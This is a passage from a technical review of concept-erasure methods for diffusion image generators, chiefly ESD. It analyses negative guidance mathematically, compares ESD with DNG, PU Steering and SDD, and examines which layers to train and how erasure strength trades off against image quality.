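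In the one-dimensional example with $\eta = 1$, image and noise contribute equal power when $x_t = \sqrt{0.5}\,x_0 + \sqrt{0.5}\,\epsilon$. At this noise level, adding noise first turns $P(x)$ into $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ and $P(x \mid c)$ into $\mathcal{N}(0.71,\; 0.9)$, and tilting then gives $\mathcal{N}(-0.88,\; 1.13)$. ESD's target represents the score of this distribution. Tilting first gives $\mathcal{N}(-1.67,\; 1.33)$ as before, and adding noise turns it into $\mathcal{N}(-1.18,\; 1.17)$. A diffusion model needs the score of this second distribution to sample from the stated density.

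The reason is general. A noisy image could have come from many clean ones. An appendix to *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) writes out both orders for ordinary guidance, and with the exponent $-\eta$ the formulas become

$$\text{tilt, then noise:}\quad p_t(x_t)\;\mathbb{E}\left[P(c \mid x_0)^{-\eta} \mid x_t\right]$$

$$\text{noise, then tilt:}\quad p_t(x_t)\;\mathbb{E}\left[P(c \mid x_0) \mid x_t\right]^{-\eta}$$

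up to constants. The first averages a power and the second takes the power of an average. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from a clean image with $P(c \mid x_0) = 0.8$ and one with 0.1. With $\eta = 1$ the first factor is $(1.25 + 10)/2 \approx 5.6$, and the second is $1/0.45 \approx 2.2$. For negative exponents the first is never the smaller of the two, and the gap is widest where the outcome is still undecided. Compared with the correct rule, then, ESD's target gives too little credit to noisy images that could still turn out well.

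*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) establishes this mismatch for ordinary guidance, showing that noising and tilting "do not commute". The argument doesn't depend on the sign of the guidance. In the paper's counterexample, every image either certainly fits the prompt or certainly doesn't, so $P(c \mid x)$ is 0 or 1, and raising it to any positive power changes nothing. The tilted distribution is therefore the same at every guidance strength, yet guided samples become less diverse as the strength grows.

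Gao, Zha and colleagues (2025), in *REG*, locate the error in the derivation. It takes gradients of a density for finished images, so the resulting rule holds only at noise level zero, but samplers apply it at every other level. The formula can't be imposed on all levels at once, because the denoising process determines each level's distribution from the one before, and the distributions therefore can't be chosen independently. Gao and colleagues show that a consistent version exists. At each step, it uses the expected value of the reweighting factor over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, as in the first formula above. Computing that expectation is intractable for a real model, and they treat ordinary guidance as an approximation to it.

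In the one-dimensional example, we can calculate exactly which distribution the samplers follow instead of the stated density, because every density is normal and the samplers' equations have exact solutions. The table assumes perfect predictions, very small steps and a start from pure noise. The deterministic sampler corresponds to DDIM, which adds no new noise during sampling, and the random sampler corresponds to DDPM, which adds some at each step.

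| Strength | Stated density | Deterministic sampler | Random sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\mathcal{N}(-1.67,\; 1.33)$ | $\mathcal{N}(-1.16,\; 1.25)$ | $\mathcal{N}(-1.25,\; 1.27)$ |
| 3 | $\mathcal{N}(-15,\; 4)$ | $\mathcal{N}(-4.05,\; 1.95)$ | $\mathcal{N}(-4.77,\; 2.15)$ |
| 4 | does not exist | $\mathcal{N}(-5.83,\; 2.44)$ | $\mathcal{N}(-7.21,\; 2.87)$ |
| 7.5 | does not exist | $\mathcal{N}(-14.5,\; 5.33)$ | $\mathcal{N}(-21.7,\; 8.63)$ |

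The mean for the random sampler is $-5\,(0.8^{-\eta} - 1)$. Neither sampler produces the stated density in any row, and their results differ from each other. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) recounts that Bradley and Nakkiran proved the corresponding result for positive guidance in 2024.

The mismatch softens the edit here. At strength 3 the samplers stop around $-4$ or $-5$ instead of going to $-15$, and at strength 4 they still return a valid distribution even though the stated density can no longer be normalised. Training and sampling therefore need not break down when this happens, but the density no longer explains the samples. The last row, however, shows what a user gets from a perfect ESD student with $\eta = 1$ at a guidance scale of 7.5, and those samples lie very far from anything the original model would draw.

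The direction of the error also varies from case to case. *Rectified Diffusion Guidance for Conditional Generation* (Xia, Xue and colleagues, 2024) solves a similar case for positive guidance, in which the images for a prompt follow $\mathcal{N}(m, 1)$ and all images follow $\mathcal{N}(0, 2)$. At a guidance scale of 3, the deterministic sampler gives $\mathcal{N}(2m,\; 0.25)$. The tilted density is $\mathcal{N}(1.5m,\; 0.5)$, so the sampler overshoots in this case.

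An ESD model therefore does not sample from the stated density, even with a perfect fit, an unchanged unconditional prediction, a guidance scale of 1 and unlimited sampling steps. The density is still useful as motivation because it gives the right direction, away from the concept, but it poorly predicts how far the model moves or how varied its images remain.

### A strength that depends on the image

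Koulischer and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the constant guidance strength. They criticise a formula they call negative prompting, which is the same as ESD's negatively guided target. It pushes weakly near the concept and strongly far from it, the opposite of what one would want.

The one-dimensional example shows why. The concept direction corresponds to the gradient of $\log P(c \mid x)$, which here equals $(5 - x)/4$. This gradient is zero at $x = 5$, where the concept is most probable, and its magnitude grows in proportion to the distance from that point.

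Dynamic Negative Guidance (DNG), their remedy, starts from a different aim. It tries to sample the images that do not show the concept:

$$P(x \mid \text{not } c) \propto P(x)\left(1 - P(c \mid x)\right)$$

This density can always be normalised, since it never divides by anything that might vanish. Taking the gradient of its logarithm at each noise level with the chain rule brings back the familiar concept direction, now with a variable strength:

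$$\epsilon_{\text{DNG}} = u - \lambda(x_t, t)\,d, \qquad \lambda(x_t, t) = \lambda_0\,\frac{P(c \mid x_t)}{1 - P(c \mid x_t)}$$

The fraction is the odds that the noisy image will turn into the concept. If those odds are negligible, the guidance switches itself off. If the concept is almost certain, the strength grows without limit. In the example, with the concept again at 5% of all images and no added noise, the two rules compare as follows:

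| Position $x$ | $P(c \mid x)$ | Push with constant $\eta = 1$ | Push with DNG, $\lambda_0 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-15$ | below $10^{-21}$ | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the pushes are to the left. The constant rule pushes hardest on an image at $-15$ that is unrelated to the concept.

DNG with $\lambda_0 = 1$ also avoids the order-of-operations problem. Its reweighting factor has an exponent of 1, so the average of the power equals the power of the average. Ideal samplers with the exact odds therefore produce the intended distribution. Koulischer and colleagues confirmed this for mixtures of one-dimensional Gaussians. DNG reproduced the distribution without the unwanted peak, while the constant rule failed completely.

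The difficulty is that a diffusion model doesn't output $P(c \mid x_t)$. DNG estimates it along the way. It begins with a guess for the concept's overall frequency. After each denoising step, it checks whether the new noisy image lies closer to the point $\mu_c$ that the model predicts for the concept or to the point $\mu$ that it predicts without a prompt. With $s_t^2$ for the variance of the random part of the step, the update is

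$$\log P(c \mid x_{t-1}) = \log P(c \mid x_t) - \frac{1}{2 s_t^2}\left(\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_c\rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t-1} - \mu\rVert^2\right)$$

Landing closer to $\mu_c$ raises the probability. The raw estimate fluctuates a lot, so Koulischer and colleagues multiply the difference by about 0.2 and can add a small constant that favours an increase. Without this constant, drops tend to outweigh rises, because a model of the concept can be very wrong about an unrelated image, while the unconditional model is rarely wrong.

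They tested DNG on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs by steering an unconditional model away from one class. A second network, trained only on that class, supplied the conditional prediction. On all four CIFAR-10 classes they show, when the settings were strict enough to leave very few forbidden images, DNG had a better FID and kept the other classes in better balance than the constant rule and SLD did.

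The evidence from Stable Diffusion is thin. Koulischer and colleagues tested five prompts on version 2, such as "English breakfast", which nearly always produces an egg. Both DNG and the constant rule could remove the egg. When the unwanted concept was an unrelated skyline, the constant rule still altered the breakfast, while DNG left it almost unchanged. They did not use a classifier to check whether the unwanted objects had gone, and they caution that the failure in one dimension may be less severe in high-dimensional spaces. Many users do get tolerable results from constant negative guidance.

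Variable strength has since turned up in flow matching as well. Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, subtract one distribution from another, with the target $(1 + \beta)\,\pi^+ - \beta\,\pi^-$, where $\pi^+$ is the distribution to keep and $\pi^-$ the one to avoid. The result can be negative in places, so it is not a probability density. They prove, under regularity assumptions, that an ideal sampler nevertheless never enters the negative regions and follows the target exactly wherever it does go. The strength in their formula depends on the ratio $r = \pi^-/\pi^+$ at the current point:

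$$\lambda = \frac{\beta r}{1 + \beta - \beta r}$$

If $\pi^+$ is the distribution of all images, $\pi^-$ is the distribution of images of the concept, and $\beta/(1 + \beta)$ is the concept's share of all images, a line of algebra shows that this equals DNG's odds. In their two-dimensional tests, weak constant guidance left samples near the unwanted clusters, and strong constant guidance pushed samples into regions where the desired distribution has almost no mass.

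### Sampling the intended density exactly

DNG is exact only if its estimate of the odds is, and nobody has a bound on that estimate's error. Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, remove this limitation at the cost of more computation. Their target is

$$P_{\text{target}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(1 - P(c \mid x)\right)^{\lambda}$$

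With $\lambda = 0$ this is the original distribution, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the distribution of images without the concept. Larger values also make borderline cases less likely. Here $\lambda$ has a definite meaning in terms of densities, unlike the strength in constant guidance.

PU Steering generates a batch of images together and can use any existing form of negative guidance to propose each denoising step. It gives each image a weight that records how far its path has departed from the one the target requires. When a few images hold most of the weight, it resamples the batch in proportion to the weights, copying some images and dropping others. This procedure, called sequential Monte Carlo, corrects the bias of the guidance used to make the proposals.

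The weights require $P(c \mid x)$, so the method trains a small classifier during sampling. The classifier has examples of the concept and unlabelled examples of everything, but none labelled "not the concept", so the method uses positive-unlabelled learning, from which it takes its name. If the concept's overall share is known, the method can estimate the negatives by subtracting the concept's contribution from the unlabelled set.

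Takagi and Sugiyama prove that the weighted samples converge to the target as the number of images generated together grows. The proof assumes that the true classifier is among those the program can learn, and that $P(c \mid x)$ stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, which excludes images that certainly lack the concept. It also assumes the classifier is trained on a separate batch, whereas the practical version uses the same batch for training and weighting.

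Their first experiment gives the clearest measurement of what constant guidance does to a distribution. They built random mixtures of twelve clusters in three dimensions and declared three clusters forbidden. For each method they measured the leak, which is the average probability that a sample belongs to a forbidden cluster, and the Wasserstein distance between the samples and the correct distribution. The oracle has access to the true score of the target. The figures are averages over 50 trials:

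| Method | Leak | Distance from the correct distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.012 | 1.5 |
| No guidance | 0.253 | 3.6 |
| Constant, $\eta = 0.5$ | 0.068 | 9.7 |
| Constant, $\eta = 1$ | 0.018 | 20.5 |
| DNG, strength 1 | 0.052 | 1.6 |
| DNG, strength 2 | 0.015 | 3.5 |
| PU Steering | 0.012 | 1.8 |

Constant guidance at $\eta = 1$ avoids the forbidden clusters almost as well as the oracle. But its samples are much further from the correct distribution than unguided samples, because they concentrate in a few of the remaining clusters. Counting only forbidden outputs would not reveal this problem.

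In another experiment, the task was to suppress Van Gogh's style in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prompt described a painted cafe terrace beneath the stars without naming Van Gogh, but the images often looked like his work. A detector estimated how strongly each image showed the style. With 128 images per batch, PU Steering reduced the average score to 0.235. For comparison, Takagi and Sugiyama kept the 2,048 least Van Gogh-like of 8,192 ordinary images, which averaged 0.238. PU Steering also had the lowest FID, 28.10, measured against a reference set selected in the same way. Halving the batch worsened both figures, to 0.276 and 33.46. The constant rule reduced the style only at FIDs above 80.

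These results cover only one prompt and one style, and the FIDs can't be compared with those on COCO photographs. Takagi and Sugiyama also didn't test ESD, which they mistakenly cite among methods that don't train the network.

### What carries over to a trained student

These results all concern a frozen model with a formula added at sampling time, but some also apply to ESD. If a student reproduces the negatively guided target at every noisy image the sampler visits, the sampler receives the same numbers as it would from the formula and takes the same steps. It follows, without any experiment, that for such a student the coefficient $-\alpha\eta$ is exact, the push far from the concept is excessive, and the sampler fails to sample the stated density.

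We can only infer how closely a real student resembles this ideal one. ESD generates its training inputs at a guidance scale of 3, so once the student is well trained, those inputs come from paths with a coefficient near $-3\eta$. Sampling at scale 7.5 follows paths with a coefficient of $-7.5\eta$, and the student has had little or no training on the images along those paths.

The teacher is unreliable there too. *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a denoising network is accurate only around noised versions of its training data. Far from any ordinary image, the teacher's two predictions may both be wrong, and the target is built from their difference. The network might turn this into garbled pictures, or it might smooth out the extremes and produce ordinary scenes that lack the concept. The one-dimensional example can't show which would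 happen, because its predictions are perfect everywhere. ESD's good FID on COCO can't show it either, because COCO captions describe everyday scenes and the prediction in question is the one for the concept's name alone.

It is also an inference that a student could learn the better rules. Koulischer and colleagues prove that, for samplers that add fresh noise, the probability $P(c \mid x_t)$ depends on the current noisy image, not on the path that led to it. In principle, then, one network could learn DNG's variable strength, with the target $u - \lambda(x_t, t)\,d$ in place of ESD's. PU Steering is harder to distil because it copies and drops images within a batch rather than making a prediction about each image. A student would have to learn from the finished pictures instead. Neither group trained a student. A user's guidance scale $\alpha$ would multiply the variable strength just as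 it multiplies $\eta$, giving $u - \alpha\lambda(x_t, t)\,d$, so even a perfect DNG student would sample the intended distribution only at $\alpha = 1$.

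## Which layers should be trained?

Two students trained on different weights can match ESD's target equally well for the prompt "Van Gogh" and still respond differently to every other prompt. Gandikota and colleagues therefore use ESD-x, which trains only the cross-attention layers, for artists' styles, where the edit should act only when the prompt names the artist. They use ESD-u, which trains the other layers, for nudity and objects, where the edit should act whatever the prompt says. This reasoning holds up fairly well. The main evidence against it is a single number from 2023, and the same group got a very different result a year later.

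### Why the same loss spreads differently

Write $e_j$ for the text encoder's vector for token $j$, and $h_i$ for the image features at position $i$. To that position, a cross-attention layer adds

$$W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_V\, e_j$$

where the weight $a_{ij}$ depends on how well the query $W_Q h_i$ matches the key $W_K e_j$. ESD-x trains these four matrices.

Take the value matrix $W_V$. Under plain gradient descent, every training step adds terms of the form $g\,e_j^\top$ to it, where $g$ depends on the error and $e_j$ comes from the training prompt. If a user's prompt later contains a token with vector $e'$, each of these terms changes that token's value by

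$$g\,(e_j \cdot e')$$

The edit therefore carries over in proportion to the overlap between the two token vectors, so a near-synonym of the training word gets most of the edit and a token with no overlap gets none. The same applies to $W_K$. This fits the Eiffel Tower experiment, in which erasing a paraphrase also partly erased the name. The rule is only approximate, because the Adam optimiser rescales each entry of the update separately and $W_Q$ takes image features as input instead of text.

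The layers that ESD-u trains take only image features as input, so the edit carries over between noisy images with similar features. A partly denoised nude figure produces similar features whether the prompt was "nudity" or "Japan body". Some information about the prompt does reach these layers through the frozen cross-attention, so ESD-u could in principle learn to apply the edit only when the prompt names the concept, but no term in the loss encourages this.

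Even ESD-x can't confine the edit to the concept's name, because Stable Diffusion makes its unconditional prediction by passing the empty prompt through the same cross-attention layers as any other prompt. The text encoder puts the same start marker in front of every prompt and reads from left to right, so the marker's vector is identical in all prompts, including the empty one. Any change that training makes to how the layers process this vector also shifts the unconditional prediction. Gandikota and colleagues report no direct measurement of this shift for either variant.

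### ESD-u is not the whole denoiser

ESD-u, the broader of the two variants, trains every layer of the U-Net except cross-attention. The "u" refers to what Gandikota and colleagues call unconditional layers, which their project page defines as all layers except cross-attention. Despite the "u", ESD-u trains the prediction for the concept's name, as ESD-x does, and not the unconditional prediction.

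In *train esd class*, a copy of the training script on Hugging Face, the ESD-u option also skips the network's output layers and the layers that encode the noise level. The script can instead train only the self-attention layers, everything except the output and noise-level layers, or, with the "full" option, every weight in the U-Net.

Results for full training are hard to find. The tables in the ESD paper and in both papers from the SDD group cover only ESD-x and ESD-u. The documentation for an evaluation toolkit, eval-learn's *ESD*, describes "full" as giving maximum erasure with the highest risk of over-erasure, but it includes no measurements. The warning is plausible because full training includes every weight that either variant trains, so it can fit the target at least as closely but can also disturb other prompts in at least as many ways.

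*Ablating Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, 2023) compares different sets of layers, but for a method that replaces the concept with a broader one, such as Grumpy Cat with an ordinary cat. ESD's training target instead steers the model away from the concept, so we can't conclude from this comparison which layers ESD should train.

The choice of variant also matters when reading other people's benchmarks. The eval-learn toolkit recommends training the non-cross-attention layers to erase nudity, but its default settings train the cross-attention layers with "nudity" as the concept. An "ESD" score obtained with these defaults therefore measures the variant that ESD's inventors advise against for nudity. The toolkit also recommends ESD-x for specific objects, whereas Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u for their ten object classes.

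### Styles: narrow, but not always thorough

Some artists may want their styles removed and others may not, so a style edit should affect only the targeted artist. Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with both variants and compared pictures in other styles. ESD-u removed features of Van Gogh's style from pictures in many other artists' styles, while ESD-x left the other styles nearly unchanged.

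This comparison consists of sample pictures. The user study included only ESD-x, so there are no human ratings of how much worse ESD-u would be. ESD-x also has side effects, since the earlier LPIPS test showed smaller changes to unrelated styles.

*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024), the SDD group's second paper, shows that ESD-u changes unrelated images more than ESD-x does, although it tested the erasure of nudity instead of style. On images generated from 10,000 everyday COCO captions, the LPIPS distance from the original model's images was 0.225 for ESD-u-3 and 0.151 for ESD-x-3. Even the weaker ESD-u-1 changed the images more than ESD-x-3 did, with a distance of 0.207. FID was almost the same for ESD-u-3 and ESD-x-3, at about 18.5, so the extra change did not make the images less like real photographs overall. However,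 ESD-u-3's images matched the captions slightly less well, with a CLIP score of 0.262 against 0.268 for ESD-x-3.

That paper also gives a less flattering picture of how thoroughly ESD-x removes a style. For each of three painters, Kim and colleagues generated 1,000 images from prompts of the form "a painting of [object] in the style of [artist]", and used a CLIP model to classify the artist:

| Artist | Recognised, unedited model | Recognised, ESD-x-1 |
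|---|---|---|
| Vincent van Gogh | 95.9% | 45.0% |
| Leonid Afremov | 99.9% | 13.5% |
| Edward Hopper | 97.6% | 64.4% |

ESD-x should work best on prompts that name the artist, as these do, yet the classifier still recognised Hopper in nearly two thirds of the images. This looks much worse than the user study's result, but that study covered different artists, and a classifier may respond to a subject or composition that people would not count as style. Kim and colleagues did not run ESD-u on styles, so this test does not show whether training the other layers would have removed more.

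### Nudity: three results that don't agree

Nudity calls for a broad edit, because prompts that don't mention it can still produce it. On the sexual category of I2P, Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD-u-3 cut the share of images judged unsafe from 35% to 12%, while ESD-x-3 only cut it to 23%. The order was the same in all seven I2P categories. ESD-x-3 also left more flagged images than ESD-u-1 in every category, so tripling the erasure strength did not make up for training the wrong layers.

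The SDD group's first paper, by Kim and colleagues, reported the opposite. In its "[country] body" test, 14.3% of images contained nudity with ESD-x-3, compared with 43.3% with ESD-u-3. They concluded that ESD-x is much more effective at removing nudity and used it as their version of ESD in the twenty-concept test.

Their 2024 paper repeats the test with the same prompt template and number of images. ESD-x-3 gives the same result to two decimal places, but ESD-u-3 now leaves only 4.4%.

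| Test | Unedited | ESD-u-3 | ESD-x-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P sexual prompts, Gandikota and colleagues | 35% | 12% | 23% |
| "[country] body", Kim and colleagues, 2023 | 74.2% | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| "[country] body", Kim and colleagues, 2024 | 74.2% | 4.4% | 14.3% |
| The same, counting only exposed body parts | 32.1% | 0.5% | 3.0% |

So the conflict is mostly between the SDD group's two papers, and their later figures agree with Gandikota and colleagues' claim that ESD-u removes more nudity. The group doesn't mention the change in the 2024 paper's results section or in its description of the ESD baselines.

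The last row also suggests that the 2023 "nude" percentages most likely count every image with a high unsafe score, including suggestive pictures of clothed people. Kim and colleagues labelled the 74.2% as nudity in 2023, but in 2024 the same figure appears as the share of images that NudeNet rated unsafe, and fewer than half as many images contained exposed body parts.

### What could explain the 43%?

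The choice of prompts probably explains part of the difference between the two groups. "Japan body" is a short prompt, and its main word is close in meaning to "nudity", so an edit in the cross-attention layers should reach it easily. Many I2P prompts are long descriptions with no such word. ESD-x-3 left about a fifth of the original unsafe images on the "body" prompts, compared with about two thirds on the sexual I2P prompts. But this only explains why ESD-x does better on the "body" prompts, not why ESD-u fails on them or why ESD-u-3 went from 43.3% to 4.4% on the same kind of prompt.

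The detectors also differ. The I2P figures from Gandikota and colleagues include images that only Q16 flagged, possibly for content that an edit to erase nudity would not remove. Kim and colleagues used only NudeNet, with a threshold of 0.7 because of its many false alarms. A different threshold would change the percentages and could even reverse the order of the two variants if one produced many borderline images. However, the figures for the unedited model and ESD-x-3 are identical in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that the detector and its threshold stayed the same.

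The remaining possible cause is the ESD-u-3 model itself. In both papers, the training word was "nudity" and the strength was 3. Stopping too early is an unlikely cause, because Kim and colleagues observed in 2023 that most of ESD's effect appeared within 500 steps, with little change between 1,000 and 2,000. A bad run is possible, since ESD trains on one image at a time and neither paper reports repeated runs. The code may also have differed. The original script selects layers by name, but Kim and colleagues used the diffusers library, which gives some of the same layers different names. Copying the layer filter from one to the other could slightly change which weights are trained without causing an error message. This is a guess with no direct evidence.

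The 2023 paper also says in its text that ESD-x worked much better, so any mistake happened before anyone wrote the table. A misplaced decimal point in the table is therefore unlikely, even though 4.33% would be close to the later 4.44%.

A proper test would train each variant several times and run all the models on both sets of prompts with both detectors. None of these papers does this. Until someone does, the 43.3% figure is weak evidence against ESD-u, because the group that published the figure either could not reproduce it or had reason to replace it.

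### Can cross-attention be enough?

Kim and colleagues argued in 2024 that removing nudity doesn't require training layers other than cross-attention, because SDD, which trains only cross-attention, left fewer unsafe images than either ESD variant. They suspect that ESD's negatively guided target caused the weaker results of ESD-x.

The result shows that a cross-attention edit can erase more than ESD-x does, at least on "body" prompts. The choice of layers may still matter for ESD, since ESD-u-3 beat ESD-x-3 in the same table. SDD differs from ESD in several ways, including the target, the teacher and the number of training steps. Kim and colleagues report no version of SDD that trains the other layers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the layers. The "body" prompts are also an easy test for cross-attention, for the reason given above. A prompt that leads to nudity without any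 related word is a harder test.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the training word limits ESD-x. Kim and colleagues asked five people to judge whether generated images contained nudity, trained a small model to predict their answers, and used the highest-scoring images to learn a new token vector. They then trained ESD on this vector instead of the word "nudity". The unsafe share fell from 14.3% to 4.2% for ESD-x-3, and from 4.4% to 0.8% for ESD-u-3. With a better description of the concept, ESD-x-3 did about as well as ESD-u-3 had done with the plain word. This would be expected if a cross-attention edit affects other words only to the extent that their token vectors overlap with the one used in training. But the improvement was more in suggestive images than in actual nudity, as the share with exposed body parts rose slightly for ESD-x-3, from 3.0% to 3.3%.

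### Offensive words inside the picture

Newer generators can write legible text, including slurs, on signs and T-shirts. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) tests whether existing safety methods can prevent harmful text without spoiling harmless text. The prompts ask for scenes such as a panda holding a sign with a given word. A text-recognition program then reads the image, and an F1 score measures how well the characters it finds match the requested word, with 100 as a perfect match.

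ESD did poorly. At the learning rate that Kumar and colleagues judged best, the score for offensive words fell from 31.5 to 27.8, and the score for harmless words fell further, from 33.2 to 28.2. The score for harmless words fell more at all ten learning rates they tried. ESD did better at the chosen learning rate on a measure based on how many letters one would have to change to recover the requested word, garbling offensive words more than harmless ones.

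Neither measure is very informative here, because Kumar and colleagues ran ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which can barely render legible text. Its score of 31.5 leaves little to erase, whereas Stable Diffusion 3, on which they tested other methods, scored above 90 for offensive words before any edit. They considered ESD incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, and they acknowledge that ESD's results may be an artefact of the older model's poor text rendering.

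They also conclude that ESD is ineffective "especially when fine-tuning cross-attention parameters", but their experiments don't support the word "especially" because they have no ESD-u run for comparison. They state in the appendix that they used ESD-x, although the main text describes ESD as training cross-attention and feed-forward layers, which matches neither variant. The poor result could come from the choice of layers, from ESD's loss, or from the base model, which could hardly spell before fine-tuning.

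## How strong should the negative guidance be?

The choice of layers determines which prompts an edit affects, and the erasure strength η determines how far the edit pushes the model away from the concept. For nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, η = 1 already removes most of what ESD can remove, and each further gain comes with a larger tradeoff than the last. But η is only one of several settings that control an edit's strength, and papers often use the same name for different settings.

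### Three scales that are easy to confuse

The erasure strength η sets how far the training target moves from the unconditional prediction, in the direction away from the concept. At η = 0 the target is the unconditional prediction. Gandikota and colleagues trained models with η set to 1, 3 and 10.

The program uses a second scale when it generates the noisy training images. This scale only affects which images the student trains on and isn't part of the target. The original ESD code sets it to 3, and *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) keeps that value in its version of ESD for FLUX, a newer flow-matching generator with 12 billion parameters.

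The third is the guidance scale α, which a user sets after training. Gandikota and colleagues tested their nudity models at 7.5. With an ideal student, the guidance term has a coefficient of −αη, so a user can weaken or strengthen the edit by changing α, without changing the weights. Whoever releases an edited model chooses η but can't control α, so it makes sense to test the model at several values of α.

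The symbols also vary between papers, which adds to the confusion. Grebe and colleagues write γ for ESD's strength and use η for the weight of a repulsion term in their own method. The SDD paper writes s_s for the guidance strength.

### What does a stronger push buy?

Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with ESD-u at three strengths. They then generated 1,000 images for each of the ten Imagenette classes and checked how often a classifier still recognised the object. The last column divides the accuracy lost from the row above by the extra points of nudity removed.

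| η | Nudity removed | Object accuracy lost | Accuracy lost per extra point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 92% | 34% | 5 |

The paper doesn't specify whether the accuracy losses are in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy, but they rise just as steeply either way.

Strong guidance looks better in the same results if we count the images that still show exposed body parts. There are 134 at η = 1, and there would be about 96 at η = 3 and 64 at η = 10. Going from 1 to 10 therefore halves the remaining nudity and multiplies the damage to objects by five. A children's service might accept that tradeoff, but hardly anyone who wants a general image generator would.

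Even with η = 10, ESD-u does worse than SLD at its maximum setting on the combined NudeNet and Q16 detector. The detector flags 8% of ESD-u's images in the sexual category of I2P, compared with 6% of SLD's, and SLD also does better in the other six categories. Gandikota and colleagues nevertheless write in a caption that ESD-u-10 beats SLD's maximum setting in all categories. That could only be true of some other measure, perhaps body parts alone.

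### Why a better FID need not mean better images

COCO FID improves slightly at η = 1, from 14.50 to 13.68, but clearly worsens at η = 3, rising to 17.27. The worsening is better evidence of a change in quality than the improvement is.

FID runs every image through a network that turns it into a list of features. It then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features for real photographs ($r$) and generated images ($g$):

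$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The FID formula contains only averages over whole sets of images, so removing nudity, which COCO lacks, can move $\mu_g$ towards $\mu_r$ and lower the score even if no single picture looks better. FID also ignores the captions.

The improvement of 0.82 is also small, and a later test didn't reproduce it. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an FID of 16.7 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 18.18 after ESD had erased nudity. The CLIP score doesn't settle the matter, because Gandikota and colleagues found almost the same value at η = 1 (0.1585) and η = 3 (0.1586), and real photographs scored lower than either, at 0.1561.

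Grebe and colleagues use a more informative version of FID, which compares the edited model's images with the original model's images instead of with photographs. The unedited model then scores 0 by definition, and any shift in the distribution of images raises the score.

### The same dial on three other generators

In *OBLIVIATE*, Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) apply ESD's formula to autoregressive generators, which build an image from a sequence of discrete tokens instead of removing noise. They varied η on three such models and measured nudity with NudeNet on four prompt sets, two of which other researchers designed to get around safety measures. The nudity column below averages the four results. FID is measured against a separate set of reference images, so the values can't be compared with those on COCO.

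| Generator | η | Images with nudity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | unedited | 43.9% | 14.24 |
| | 1 | 4.7% | 14.72 |
| | 2 | 3.7% | 15.41 |
| | 3 | 3.7% | 16.09 |
| | 4 | 4.4% | 16.48 |
| Emu3-Gen | unedited | 39.9% | 12.14 |
| | 1 | 4.8% | 15.33 |
| | 1.25 | 6.3% | 17.24 |
| | 1.5 | 3.9% | 20.63 |
| | 2 | 2.3% | 25.62 |
| Janus-Pro | unedited | 37.7% | 12.39 |
| | 1 | 10.8% | 12.56 |
| | 8 | 6.6% | 13.78 |
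| | 10 | 6.3% | 12.31 |
| | 12 | 6.7% | 13.08 |

On Liquid, η = 2 and η = 3 work best, though the differences are small. On Ring-A-Bell, one of the four prompt sets, η = 1 does better, with 1.05% against 4.21% at η = 3. These percentages fit a set of 95 prompts, so the difference is between one image and four.

Increasing the guidance strength harms image quality far more in Emu3-Gen. Doubling η from 1 to 2 removes about half of the remaining nudity but raises FID by more than ten points. The CLIP score, which measures how well the image matches the caption, rises slightly from 13.41 to 13.60, so it doesn't reveal the damage.

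Janus-Pro tolerates much larger values, and Shakibania and colleagues recommend 10 as its default. Anything from 8 to 12 gives nearly the same result.

These three values of η are not directly comparable. For nudity, Shakibania and colleagues trained Liquid for 1,000 steps, Emu3-Gen for 30 and Janus-Pro for 400, the last at a learning rate 20 times that of the other two, and these differences in training may explain part of the difference in η. In these models, the formula also works on scores for the possible next tokens, which the program then converts into probabilities. Because the list of tokens is finite, the result is a valid distribution at any η. Noise predictions have no similar guarantee, so the success of η = 10 on Janus-Pro doesn't justify using it on Stable Diffusion.

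### Training length and learning rate

If training stops early, the student doesn't reach its target, so a short run can act like a small η. At the first training step, the student's error is $(1 + \eta)$ times the concept direction. A larger η therefore makes the gradient larger without changing its direction. The Adam optimiser largely cancels differences in gradient size, so the first updates at η = 1 and η = 10 are almost the same.

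A student with η = 1 stops steering towards the concept halfway to its target, after moving by one full concept direction. At η = 10 the same distance is only one eleventh of the way, so η mainly determines how far the student keeps going afterwards. This is an idealisation, since the student learns at different speeds on different noisy images, but it fits Kim and colleagues' observation that ESD changed little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. By then the student had probably got about as close to its target as it could.

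Grebe and colleagues used training length as their only dial when they ran ESD on FLUX. They fixed η at 1 and the learning rate at $10^{-3}$, then chose the number of steps to balance erasure against damage:

| Concept | Steps | Concept found, before | Concept found, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 100 | 100% | 1% |
| Stitch, a cartoon character | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Nudity, risky prompts | 500 | 52% | 47% |
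| Gore, risky prompts | 500 | 84% | 74% |

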